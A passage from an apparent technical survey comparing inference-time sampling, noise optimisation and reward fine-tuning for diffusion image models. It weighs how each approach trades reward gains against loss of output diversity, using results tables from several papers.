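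In the toxicity test on SSD-LM, guidance and Feynman–Kac steering with eight particles reached similar reward, producing toxic text 22.3% and 25.0% of the time. Guidance raised perplexity from 23.2 to 40.3, while steering raised it only to 23.9, losing almost no fluency. Guidance also increased Distinct-1 from 46% to 53%, which shows that worse text can score higher on diversity.

*NoiseTilt* puts a noise-like version of the reward gradient into the noise term. An ordinary step is $x_{t-1}=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, so adding a vector to $\epsilon$ has the same effect as adding $\sigma$ times that vector to $\mu$. Moving the gradient from the mean to the noise term therefore makes no difference by itself. Any benefit comes from giving the gradient Gaussian statistics, which leave the latent with a normal amount of noise for its stage.

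### Can better sampling prevent over-optimisation?

SMC can use guided steps as its proposals and correct for the guidance by multiplying each particle's weight by the base model's probability of the step divided by the guided probability. DAS does this and also tempers the reward, keeping its influence weak early on and raising it gradually. Kim, Kim and Park (2025) claim in their title, *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, that DAS avoids over-optimising the reward. Su and colleagues use a similar schedule and also start with many particles and reduce the number as the image takes shape.

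Jain and colleagues tested DAS in a setting where they could check the target directly. They steered a model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, towards one class at a time. The reward was a classifier's log-probability for that class, which is at most zero. The tilted distribution should then match real images of the class, and a lower FID means a closer match.

| Method | FID | Average reward | CLIP diversity |
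|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance | 0.486 | −0.002 | 0.551 |
| SMC | 0.313 | −0.102 | 0.487 |
| SMC with guidance | 0.487 | −0.046 | 0.469 |
| DAS | 0.241 | −0.584 | 0.530 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | 0.195 | −0.305 | 0.542 |

The two methods closest to the target had the lowest rewards, because the classifier does not give every real photograph its highest score. Guidance had the highest reward and the highest diversity score, but many of its images were unlike anything the base model produces. DAS kept more variety than either simpler form of SMC, which supports the claim in its paper's title, and this evidence comes from researchers promoting a rival method.

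That rival, Diffusion Tree Sampling, repairs the early estimates. It stores partial samples as branches of a tree, completes a new sample from one branch, and passes the actual final reward back to every earlier state on the path. Each state's value becomes

$$V_t = \lambda\log\mathbb E\big[e^{V_{t-1}/\lambda}\big],$$

with the average taken over its branches. Later samples choose among branches using these improved values, so no compute goes to waste. The method converges to the tilted distribution as the tree grows, though a small tree gives repeated outputs if someone draws many samples from it.

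The tree-search version of the method, which returns one high-reward output, avoided over-optimisation better than SMC. With Aesthetic Score as the reward on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SMC reached the highest scores at every compute budget, but its animal pictures were visibly over-optimised. Tree search scored lower, but its pictures matched the prompts. Jain and colleagues suggest that its values take account of how common an output is. The protection this gives depends on the temperature $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.1$, an output that is one point better than another but a million times rarer counts for only $e^{10}\times10^{-6}\approx0.02$ times as much. At $\lambda=0.05$, it counts for 485 times as much.

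Oh and colleagues instead repair the starting noise. Their method, PATHS, aims at the tilted noise distribution from the theorem discussed earlier, with an estimated picture in place of the finished one. It moves the noise with the update

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,(\xi + \text{gradient term}),$$

where $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. With no reward, this leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, unlike a penalty that pulls the noise towards zero. Each move also has to pass an acceptance test that corrects for errors in the proposal.

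Such a search can get stuck near one kind of good output. PATHS therefore runs four searches at different temperatures and sometimes swaps their states, so what the hotter searches find can reach the search at the target temperature. It then passes the noise to SMC. On 30 difficult counting prompts, its average counting error was 1.7, compared with 2.5 for the best of four separate searches and 3.1 for DAS. On easy prompts it did slightly worse than both. The main results show that PATHS finds rare outputs, but they include no measure of diversity, so we can't tell from them whether it keeps more kinds of those outputs.

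### Resampling against noise optimisation

SMC's good record, like that of best-of-N, is partly due to its modest reward gains. In the four-particle test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the best particle scored only about 1.3 standard deviations above an ordinary sample, compared with roughly eight for the longest DNO runs. The Aesthetic Score experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests that SMC also damages pictures when it has enough compute to raise the reward substantially.

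Zhai and colleagues compared MIRA, their noise-optimisation method, more directly with several sampling methods, giving each the same running time and using Aesthetic Score as the reward. MIRA won 57.8% of comparisons with Feynman–Kac steering and 53.3% with best-of-50, but only 37.8% with DAS. If they used the same 45 prompts as in their main tests, these percentages correspond to 26, 24 and 17 wins, none clearly different from an even split.

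The result against DAS is still notable because it comes from the team that proposed MIRA. It suggests that a well-designed sampler can produce pictures at least as good as a cautious noise optimiser's in the same time. But the two methods may have reached different rewards in that time, and comparing single pictures doesn't measure variety, so DAS could have won while producing more similar pictures for each prompt.

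## At equal reward, does a frozen model keep more than a fine-tuned one?

In the idealised case, freezing the weights makes no difference to which outputs are possible. Write $M$ for the frozen map from noise to picture and $M'$ for the map after fine-tuning, both for the same prompt. If both are exact ODE maps, each is a one-to-one correspondence of the whole space with itself. Then $M$ has an inverse, and

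$$M'(z) = M(T(z)), \qquad T = M^{-1}\circ M'.$$

Applying $T$ to the frozen model's noise would therefore make it produce everything that the fine-tuned model does. For both approaches, the reward-tilted distribution also reaches a given average reward with the least divergence. Any advantage of freezing must come from how real programs search, what penalties they use and when they stop.

### Why reward fine-tuning loses variety

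Reinforcement learning generates pictures with the current model, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, write the gradient of the usual objective as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\Big(r(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\Big)\Big],$$

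where $\pi_\theta$ is the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the base model and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. They give two reasons for collapse. One is that the optimum is the reward-tilted distribution with temperature $\beta$, which shrinks to the single best output as $\beta$ approaches zero. But this has nothing to do with training, since a perfect inference-time sampler would follow the same distribution to the same point.

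Their other reason does concern training. The formula averages over the current model's samples, so a kind of picture the model has stopped producing contributes nothing, and the penalty can't bring it back. If one kind of picture makes up 2% of outputs, a group of 16 samples contains none of it 72% of the time.

Suppose the model in the earlier cat example is trained without a penalty, using an idealised form of policy-gradient training called natural gradient ascent. The probability $p_i$ of each kind of cat then changes at the rate $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the current average reward. After training for time $t$, the probabilities are $p_i(t)\propto p_i(0)\,e^{r_it}$, which is the tilted distribution with $\lambda=1/t$. Training for longer therefore has the same effect as lowering the temperature, and at $t=4$ white cats make up 94.6% of the output.

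GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If half the pictures in a group score 0.80 and half score 0.81, the training signal is as strong as if they had scored 0.2 and 0.8. The pressure on the model to concentrate its output therefore needn't weaken as the pictures become more alike.

Direct reward backpropagation, as in DRaFT, can also make images less varied, because its basic objective has no term for variety. The fine-tuned model uses the same weights for every prompt and noise vector, so a background that the reward model scores highly can spread to all later images.

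In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the loss during training. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for Aesthetic Score on 40 animal prompts, using DDPO, a policy-gradient method. The LPIPS column averages distances over all pictures, regardless of prompt.

| DDPO epochs | Aesthetic Score | LPIPS, all prompts | ImageReward (held out) | GPU hours |
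|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | – |
| 100 | 6.08 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 18.1 |
| 200 | 6.44 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 36.1 |
| 300 | 6.70 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 54.2 |
| 400 | 6.84 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 72.2 |
| 500 | 6.82 | 0.44 | −0.44 | 90.3 |

The first 100 epochs produced almost half of the total gain and lost only 3% of the LPIPS diversity. The last 100 produced no gain and did a lot of damage. Stopping early therefore protects a fine-tuned model, much as it protects optimised noise.

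A KL penalty helped less than one might expect. DDPO with a penalty reached a reward of 6.93 with an LPIPS of 0.47. DRaFT with a penalty kept an LPIPS of 0.59 at a reward of 6.78, but its ImageReward was only 0.23, and the run took 220 GPU hours.

### Fine-tuning that protects diversity

DRIFT, a method from Liu and colleagues, adds three things to GRPO. It generates twice as many pictures as it needs for each prompt and trains on a subset that lie close together, which removes reward outliers. It adds random noise to the numerical representation of the prompt, with more noise at the early steps. It also gives each picture a bonus for differing from the others in its group, using DreamSim, a learned measure of image similarity.

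A theorem in the paper states that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The proof treats the bonus as a potential $d$ that each step raises or lowers, so the total over a run is $\gamma^Td(x_0)$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. But such shaping preserves the optimal policy only if the potential has the same value at every end point. Here the final potential is the diversity of the finished pictures, so the bonus does change the optimal policy, which is presumably why it works.

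The table shows results with PickScore as the reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Base model | Method | DreamSim diversity | Vendi Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.748 | 79.0 | 0.265 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GRPO | 0.380 | 36.9 | 0.593 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.415 | 43.7 | 0.550 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DRIFT | 0.570 | 44.9 | 0.919 |
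| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 0.647 | 72.7 | 0.173 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GRPO | 0.376 | 36.2 | 0.735 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 39.1 | 0.741 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | DRIFT | 0.469 | 44.0 | 0.913 |

DRIFT roughly halved GRPO's loss of DreamSim diversity on the older model and cut it by about a third on the newer one, at a much higher reward. The Vendi Score, which DRIFT did not train on, improved less and was still about 40% below the base model's on both models.

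Liu and colleagues report that DRIFT's final diversity was 3.88% to 81.42% higher than that of competing methods, based on average ratios. They describe these gains as "at matched alignment", but DRIFT's final reward was also higher. If diversity falls as reward rises, the figures understate DRIFT's advantage over other trained models. The comparison includes no inference-time method that optimises a reward, so it can't show how frozen models compare.

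Lee and colleagues' method, DAV, alternates between search and training. The search phase guides and resamples partial pictures from the current model to approximate a reward-tilted distribution $\eta$. The training phase adjusts the weights to make the resulting pictures more likely. This minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\eta\,\|\,p_\theta)$, which penalises the model for giving low probability to pictures that are likely under $\eta$.

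But the target itself narrows, because each round tilts the current model instead of the original. If every round were exact and the reward undiscounted, $K$ rounds at temperature $\alpha$ would give

$$p_K(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{K r(x)/\alpha},$$

which is the same as one tilt at temperature $\alpha/K$. With the paper's $\alpha=0.005$, a single exact round would multiply the odds of a picture by $e^{20}$ for every extra 0.1 points. In practice a round makes only one small weight update, so training covers a little of that distance. Lee and colleagues found that a lower $\alpha$, or many more updates per round, reduced diversity. A variant called DAV-KL adds a penalty for leaving the original model.

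*iADD* approaches the problem through the noise-to-sample map. For a smooth one-to-one map with Jacobian $J_M$, the entropy $h$ (a measure of spread) of the outputs is

$$h(M(z)) = h(z) + \mathbb E\log|\det J_M(z)|.$$

Fine-tuning changes the second term. If training contracts the map, different noise vectors lead to more similar pictures. Noise optimisation keeps the map, but it can shrink $h(z)$ and it changes which noise vectors the average runs over. Either effect can reduce spread. *iADD* argues that updating only some of the denoising steps contracts the map less than updating all of them. Its method first updates a few early steps, which set the overall composition, and adds more as training goes on. It also prunes and branches partial pictures during training, as Feynman–Kac steering does at inference time.

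The propositions behind this schedule assume idealised optimisation, so they predict which choice is better but don't bound the results of a real run. The paper reports that, at any given level of diversity, its method's pictures match prompts better by CLIP score than those of DDPO and another fine-tuning method. Comparing methods at equal diversity is good practice, but CLIP score is a weak test of quality.

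In its survey of earlier work, the paper warns that inference-time methods lose quality at high reward, but it gives no measurement to support this. Other experiments support a limited version of the claim. When Jain and colleagues gave SMC enough compute, it visibly over-optimised its animal pictures, and volunteers preferred MIRA's low-scoring pictures to DNO's high-scoring ones. In the next comparison, a frozen-weight method raised the reward considerably with no sign of such a loss.

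### The closest comparison at equal reward

Lee and colleagues also ran DAS, the tempered SMC method described earlier, on the same frozen base model. By chance, DAS and DRaFT reached the same average Aesthetic Score.

| Method | Generator's weights | Aesthetic Score | LPIPS, all prompts | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Original | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DRaFT | Fine-tuned | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
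| DAS | Frozen | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV-KL | Fine-tuned | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAV | Fine-tuned | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

At a score of 7.22, the frozen model with DAS kept all of the base model's LPIPS diversity, while DRaFT lost 29% of it. ImageReward also fell sharply with DRaFT but rose with DAS. This is strong evidence that a good inference-time sampler can beat plain fine-tuning, especially since the researchers were not trying to promote DAS.

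Diversity-aware fine-tuning closes much of the gap. Interpolating between the two DAV variants gives an LPIPS of about 0.57 at a reward of 7.22, which would reduce the LPIPS difference from 0.19 to about 0.08. DAV also reached a reward of 8.04, well above DAS. Running the search on top of the trained DAV model raised the reward again, to 9.18, and left LPIPS at 0.53, so the two approaches can work together.

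The diversity measure is the weak point. If the evaluation used all 40 prompts with 32 pictures each, only about 2.4% of the pairs share a prompt. DAS's 0.65 is therefore almost no evidence of whether four pictures of one animal differ. DRaFT's fall to 0.46 must come mainly from pictures of different animals becoming more alike, which fits the repetitive backgrounds that Lee and colleagues saw in its output. They also plot within-prompt LPIPS during training, and it falls less for DAV and DAV-KL than for the other trained models.

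In their DNA experiment, the models design sequences of 200 letters, and the reward is predicted activity as an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that increases the activity of a gene. Diversity is the average number of edits needed to turn one sequence into another. Because the experiment has no prompts, this average measures the variety a user would get. As a check on biological validity, a separate classifier estimates how many of the sequences would lie in accessible DNA.

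| Method | Generator's weights | Predicted activity | Edit distance | Accessible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Original | 0.13 | 111.6 | 2% |
| DDPO | Fine-tuned | 7.51 | 49.1 | 13% |
| DAV | Fine-tuned | 7.71 | 87.9 | 55% |
| SVDD | Frozen | 5.06 | 64.7 | 24% |
| SGDD | Frozen | 8.66 | 110.1 | 23% |

SVDD, which picks each next state from several candidates, lost more variety than DAV and gained less reward, so freezing the weights wasn't enough to preserve variety. SGDD, another frozen sampler, kept nearly all the variety at the highest reward in the table. However, its sequences did poorly on accessibility, and their short letter patterns hardly resembled those of the most active natural enhancers. Random sequences would also have a high edit distance, so some of the variety that SGDD kept may be useless.

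### Noise Hypernetworks against direct fine-tuning

Eyring and colleagues compared their trained noise correction with fine-tuning the generator itself. Both methods used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For the noise correction, a copy of the generator's architecture with these added weights computes a change to the noise, and the unmodified generator then makes the picture.

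The team's first test rewarded redness, the red channel minus the average of green and blue. They used SANA-Sprint, training on 30 prompts and evaluating on four others: a parrot, a dolphin, a train and a car. As redness rose, ImageReward fell steeply for the fine-tuned model but not much for the noise network. The team plots ImageReward against redness, so the two methods can be compared at equal reward. However, the test covers only four prompts and doesn't measure diversity.

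The second test used ImageReward, HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIP score together, with about 70,000 training prompts. The table gives GenEval scores for prompts outside the training set. Both methods trained with one-step generation, and the columns show how well the result carried over to generation with more steps.

| SANA-Sprint | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
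| Direct fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Noise network | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The noise network also raised SD-Turbo's score from 0.49 to 0.57 and the score of a four-step version of FLUX from 0.68 to 0.72. It adds about 0.1 seconds per picture on SANA-Sprint. Searching separately for each picture takes much longer but gives better results. On the one-step model, best-of-50 reached 0.79 in 15 seconds and ReNO reached 0.81 in 30 seconds.

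Direct fine-tuning may have done badly for reasons other than the unfrozen weights. The noise network's objective penalises large corrections, while the fine-tuning run seems to have had no comparable penalty. The equivalent penalty on a one-step generator's outputs is infeasible, as noted earlier. Being able to apply the penalty is a real advantage of working in the noise, but the benefit comes from the penalty rather than from freezing the weights.

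The learning rate is another possible cause. In the redness test, the team had to fine-tune at a tenth of the noise network's rate, because otherwise the model soon produced pure red images. In the larger test, both used the higher rate. The team suggests that fine-tuning overfitted the reward, but the fine-tuned model's GenEval score fell from 0.67 to 0.59 when they cut the rank of the LoRA additions from 128 to 8. If too much freedom to fit the reward were the whole problem, smaller additions should have helped.

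They measured diversity only for the noise network, using 50 pictures for each of 553 prompts. LPIPS fell from 0.608 to 0.592. Average DINO similarity rose from 0.780 to 0.825, so the corresponding distance fell from 0.220 to 0.175, a drop of about 20%. They describe this as in the same range as the base model. The loss is noticeable, though not a collapse, for a generator whose weights never changed. These results don't show whether fine-tuning would have lost more.

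### What a fair test needs

A fair test would start both methods from the same base model and compare them on the same prompts at the same achieved reward. It would measure diversity among the responses to each prompt and count all the compute. Matching the penalty strength or the number of steps isn't enough, because methods differ in how quickly they increase reward.

| Comparison | Same base and prompts | Equal reward | Within-prompt diversity | Total compute |
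|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS and DRaFT (Lee and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No, pooled | Training only |
| DNA samplers and trained models (Lee and colleagues) | Yes, no prompts needed | No | Yes | Training only |
| Noise network and fine-tuning, redness (Eyring and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, along a curve | No | Equal epochs |
| Noise network and fine-tuning, preferences (Eyring and colleagues) | Yes | Not reported | Noise network only | Similar epochs |

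None of these comparisons meets every condition. The first comes closest, lacking only a within-prompt measure and the running time of DAS.

Compute is hard to match because fine-tuning uses it once, during training, while inference-time methods use it for every picture. DRaFT took 1.7 GPU hours to reach a reward of 7.22, and Tang and colleagues needed three minutes per picture to reach 7.20 with DNO on the same base model. Ignoring differences in hardware, DRaFT's training took as long as generating 34 pictures with DNO. DAV's 82 GPU hours would be enough for about 1,650 pictures at that rate, although DAV also reached a higher reward. A fair comparison therefore has to include how many pictures the user wants. Someone who needs a dozen could run a careful search for each, while a public service would probably have to train a model.

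### Which weights are frozen?

Noise Hypernetworks and LeNO both train a network $f$ that adjusts the input noise $z$, and they keep the generator $M$ frozen. Whether this counts as changing no weights depends on whether $f$ is considered part of the model. The images come from $M(z+f(z))$, which is a larger network with trained weights at the front. By the argument at the start of this section, ideal fine-tuning could produce the same distribution.

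Putting the trained part before the generator may still have a practical benefit besides the easier penalty. A frozen one-step generator may be unable to make some pictures from any noise vector, which may partly explain why the noise network did not turn everything red. LeNO's small losses of image diversity show that a trained correction can preserve most of that diversity, at least when the reward gains are modest.

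A trained noise network shares a drawback with fine-tuning because it changes the output for every prompt while it is switched on, including prompts its developers never tested. DNO and best-of-N affect only the picture the user is making. The noise network's effect on unseen prompts was useful when it improved their GenEval scores, but a flaw in the reward could spread to them in the same way.

Freezing the weights does make alignment reversible, as noted at the outset. Switching off the search or removing the noise network restores the base model exactly. LoRA fine-tuning is also reversible. Training adds $BA$ to the original weight matrix $W$, so the tuned model uses $W+BA$, and dropping $BA$ restores $W$. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all their image models this way, so even the badly collapsed DDPO model was fully reversible. With full fine-tuning, anyone who kept a copy of the original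 weights can go back to them, but a user who receives only the altered weights generally can't.

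## Can diversity be restored without changing the weights?

Most of the inference-time methods discussed so far score each output separately, so four near-identical pictures can receive as much reward as four different ones. If the objective also rewards differences within a batch, noise optimisation can increase variety while the generator stays frozen.

### Scoring a batch

In the earlier one-peak example, the base distribution is a standard Gaussian and the reward is $-(x-2)^2$. For a large batch with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average reward is

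$$-(m-2)^2 - s^2.$$

Gradient ascent narrows the batch because of the $-s^2$ term. Adding the batch's variance, $s^2$, to the objective cancels this term, so ascent moves every sample by the same amount and the spread stays at 1. When the mean reaches 2, the average reward is −1, which is 80% of the possible gain. The table compares three ways of reaching that reward.

| Method | Mean | Spread | KL from base (nats) |
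|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent on the reward alone, stopped early | 1.11 | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| Reward-tilted distribution | 1.22 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Ascent with the variance term | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The batch objective keeps all the variety, but its outputs end up about twice as far from the base distribution as the others.

### Optimising four images together

*It's Never Too Late* applies this idea to text-to-image models. The program draws four noise vectors for a prompt, generates the pictures, and adjusts all four vectors to raise

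$$\frac{\lambda_q}{4}\sum_i r(x_i) + \lambda_{\text{div}}V(x_1,\dots,x_4) - \frac{\lambda_{\text{reg}}}{4}\sum_i \mathrm{Reg}(z_i),$$

where $r$ scores quality, $V$ scores diversity and $\mathrm{Reg}$ is the usual length penalty. It stops when diversity reaches a target or the compute budget runs out.

The simplest choice for $V$ is the average distance between pairs of pictures, but one odd picture can inflate it. If three pictures are identical and the fourth has nothing in common with them, the average distance is 0.5, the same as if every pair were half alike. The Vendi Score is 1.75 for the first set and 2.93 for the second. The main experiments therefore use $\log\det(I+K)$, where $K$ holds the similarities between the pictures' DINO features. For four pictures, this ranges from $\ln5\approx1.61$ if they are identical to $\ln16\approx2.77$ if their features are all perpendicular.

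The table gives results on GenEval's 553 prompts. Group Inference, an earlier search method, selects four pictures from 64 ordinary candidates. HPSv2 is the quality score.

| Generator and method | Vendi Score (maximum 4) | DreamSim diversity | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, ordinary sampling | 2.00 | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| SDXL-Turbo, Group Inference | 2.77 | 0.336 | 0.273 |
| SDXL-Turbo, optimised noise | 4.00 | 0.457 | 0.292 |
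| FLUX.1 schnell, ordinary sampling | 2.01 | 0.307 | 0.304 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, Group Inference | 2.47 | 0.413 | 0.296 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, optimised noise | 2.75 | 0.446 | 0.293 |

The perfect Vendi Score is weak evidence of diversity because it uses the same similarities as the objective, so any set that maximises one also maximises the other. The rise in DreamSim diversity is better evidence, and so is a user study on 80 simple prompts, in which participants judged the optimised SDXL-Turbo sets more varied than ordinary ones in 89% of comparisons. Participants judged only variety, so the study doesn't show whether they liked the pictures.

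These results show that a frozen generator can produce much more variety than four ordinary samples usually contain. Some of that variety is not rare, because Group Inference uses only ordinary samples, and choosing four from 64 can make a kind of picture at most 16 times as common as it was among the 64.

On FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version of FLUX, the program protected quality with a threshold instead of giving HPSv2 weight in the objective. Whenever a picture's HPSv2 score fell below 0.31, the program returned the picture's noise vector to the last state that had scored above 0.31. The average score still fell. Ordinary pictures averaged 0.304, so many presumably started below the threshold and had no better state to return to.

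Another SDXL-Turbo test used a lightly weighted CLIP score as its only quality term. HPSv2 barely changed, from 0.263 to 0.261, while PickScore fell from 0.224 to 0.219. *It's Never Too Late* concludes that quality did not suffer, but this 0.005 drop in PickScore is nearly as large as the 0.006 drop from unconstrained reward optimisation on FLUX in the Hwang and Sung experiments.

An optimiser can exploit a diversity score, much as it exploits a reward. With DreamSim distance as the objective, the optimiser sometimes blurred one picture to make it differ from the rest. With colour histograms, it produced plain backgrounds in different colours.

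### Low frequencies and layout

The optimised noise vectors kept a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but their spectrum was no longer flat, with most of the change in the lowest third of the frequencies. This suggested a simpler method. The team multiplied the power at each frequency $f$ by $f^{-0.2}$ and rescaled the noise to its usual variance. This "pink" noise raised SDXL-Turbo's Vendi Score from 2.00 to 2.14 without optimisation, and HPSv2 stayed level. On FLUX.1 schnell, the Vendi Score rose from 2.01 to 2.21 and HPSv2 fell from 0.304 to 0.297. A Gaussian with this spectrum is roughly 45 nats from ordinary noise in SDXL-Turbo's 16,384 dimensions, although the distribution of images may have shifted less.

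Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling*, turn the importance of low frequencies into a hard constraint. Their method, MoNO, generates pictures one after another. The first is an ordinary sample. For each later picture, the program does the following:

1. It draws fresh noise and separates it into low and high frequencies.
2. It predicts the finished picture in one pass and extracts DINO features $v$ from it.
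3. It measures how much of $v$ the earlier pictures' features can explain, using the loss $\|Q^\top v\|^2$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those features.
4. It rotates the low-frequency part of the noise to reduce the loss, leaving its length and all the high frequencies unchanged.

The ordinary sampler generates the picture after one 30-degree rotation, or four 20-degree rotations, of the low-frequency part of the noise. For SDXL-Turbo, this part is about 580 of the noise's 16,384 numbers. Even four rotations in the same direction would move the noise by only about 31 units, while independent draws are typically 181 units apart. A small part of the noise therefore seems to have a large effect on what the picture shows.

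The main test used three fast generators and four pictures per GenEval prompt. DivGen is the method from *It's Never Too Late*, and CADS adds noise to the prompt's numerical representation. DMD2 is another one-step model.

| Generator and method | Vendi Score | CLIP-IQA | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein, ordinary sampling | 1.73 | 0.630 | 0.313 |
| FLUX.2 klein, CADS | 2.58 | 0.558 | 0.288 |
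| FLUX.2 klein, DivGen | 1.81 | 0.636 | 0.315 |
| FLUX.2 klein, MoNO, one rotation | 2.17 | 0.613 | 0.303 |
| FLUX.2 klein, MoNO, four rotations | 2.59 | 0.610 | 0.294 |
| SDXL-Turbo, ordinary sampling | 1.94 | 0.605 | 0.297 |
| SDXL-Turbo, DivGen | 2.16 | 0.576 | 0.294 |
| SDXL-Turbo, MoNO, four rotations | 2.37 | 0.619 | 0.297 |
| DMD2, ordinary sampling | 2.04 | 0.606 | 0.294 |
| DMD2, DivGen | 2.31 | 0.583 | 0.295 |
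| DMD2, MoNO, four rotations | 2.49 | 0.610 | 0.293 |

On the two one-step models, MoNO increased variety with almost no loss in measured quality. On FLUX.2 klein, HPSv2 fell by 0.019, and stronger settings increased variety further but lowered the score more. Part of that drop comes from the one-pass prediction, which poorly approximates a four-step model's output. When Shi and colleagues differentiated through all four steps instead, HPSv2 was 0.301 at the same Vendi Score, but the run took more than twice as long.

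The comparison with DivGen shows that MoNO is faster, not that it can ultimately reach more variety. Shi and colleagues limited every noise optimiser to four iterations, while the main runs in *It's Never Too Late* allowed 80 or 150. Another method in the test, from *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025), uses a contrastive loss to push apart the predicted images in a batch. On FLUX.2 klein, four iterations of this method raised the Vendi Score only to 1.76.

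Fixing the length of the noise contributed little to the HPSv2 score. The score was 0.290 with only the high frequencies fixed, close to the 0.294 with both constraints, but fell to 0.255 when only the length was fixed and all frequencies could change. The ablation doesn't report diversity, so the version with free frequencies may also have changed the pictures more.

### Why a diverse batch may not be a faithful one

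A sampler can coordinate the pictures in a batch and still be faithful to the base model in a strict sense, if each picture taken alone follows the base distribution. This condition limits how diverse the batch can be. Take the earlier cat example (60% tabby, 30% black, 10% white). If each of four pictures keeps those probabilities, a batch contains 0.4 white cats on average, however the sampler coordinates them. At most 40% of batches can then include a white cat, and independent sampling already achieves 34%. A sampler that always returned two tabbies, one black cat and one white cat would raise the share of white cats to 25% and move the distribution of a single picture 0.09 nats from the base.

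The conflict disappears if the base model produces every kind equally often. With five equally common kinds and five pictures, a program could assign one kind to each picture in random order. Each picture would keep its original distribution, and every batch would contain all five kinds, compared with an average of 3.36 for independent samples.

Coordinating the starting noise can make samples differ without changing the distribution of any one sample. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models*, generate pictures in pairs from a noise vector $z$ and its negative, $-z$. Both vectors are exactly Gaussian, so each picture follows the base model's distribution, but the two tend to differ. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pixel correlation within pairs averaged −0.47, compared with 0.05 for independent noise. Negatively correlated pixels don't guarantee different subjects,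 though, and negation coordinates only two pictures at a time.

Methods that push partial samples apart during generation generally change each sample's distribution. *Particle Guidance* (2023), which proposed one such method, acknowledges this effect for an arbitrary repulsive force and suggests learning a correction. In *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026), Vinograd, Achituve and Fetaya designed a force that moves samples around without changing their density. They prove that samples that start out independent stay independent under such a force, so diversity doesn't increase. If the samples start out correlated, the force can add variety, but it can also shift each sample's distribution.

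Their method, EDDY, therefore starts from negatively correlated noise. It subtracts the batch mean from each noise vector and rescales, which keeps every vector exactly Gaussian. In the image tests, this noise alone had no effect on the metrics. Adding the force increased diversity, and at matched diversity EDDY's images scored better than those from two repulsive methods on all four quality measures. Vinograd and colleagues found that much of the extra diversity came from the sampler's large steps, which break the exact cancellation in the theory.

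They also used a better test of fidelity than the two noise-optimisation studies. They took one picture from each batch, so that coordination within batches could not affect the result, and compared the pooled distributions using FID and CMMD. They calculated a baseline FID between two separate sets of ordinary samples. *It's Never Too Late* instead measures FID against real photographs. Its FID improved from 24.5 to 22.1 in the lightly weighted CLIP test, which might mean that optimisation recovered some variety that the fast generator had lost in training. However, the paper considers FID unreliable on so few images, and the prompts for those images also bear little resemblance to the photographs.

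### Choosing a target for the whole distribution

Howard and Nüsken (2026), in *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models*, make the trade-off explicit. Their objective is $R(\mu)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$, where $R$ scores the whole output distribution $\mu$. Under mild conditions and for a concave $R$, the best distribution satisfies

$$\mu^\star(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{\Psi(x,\mu^\star)},$$

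where $\Psi(x,\mu)$ is the rate at which $R$ changes as $\mu$ gives more probability to $x$. The formula resembles the ordinary reward tilt, but $\mu^\star$ appears on both sides because the value of another white cat depends on how common white cats already are.

If $R$ is the entropy, for example, the solution is proportional to the square root of the base probability. The cats are then 47% tabby, 33% black and 19% white. The effective number of kinds rises from 2.45 to 2.82, with a KL divergence of 0.05 nats from the base distribution.

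The program samples from the target using sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), with steps guided by the gradient of $\Psi$. Like ordinary SMC, this is exact only as the batch becomes infinitely large. Howard and Nüsken tested it on simple mixtures and proteins, not images, and they warn that resampling can leave near-duplicate images, which would defeat the purpose of a diversity reward.

One of their protein tests also shows why someone might not want to preserve the base distribution. HIV-1 protease, an enzyme the virus needs, switches between a closed and a semi-open shape. The base model generated the closed shape 83% of the time, whereas laboratory measurements suggest about 25%. Steering moved the samples closer to the measured proportions.

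### How much reward does diversity cost?

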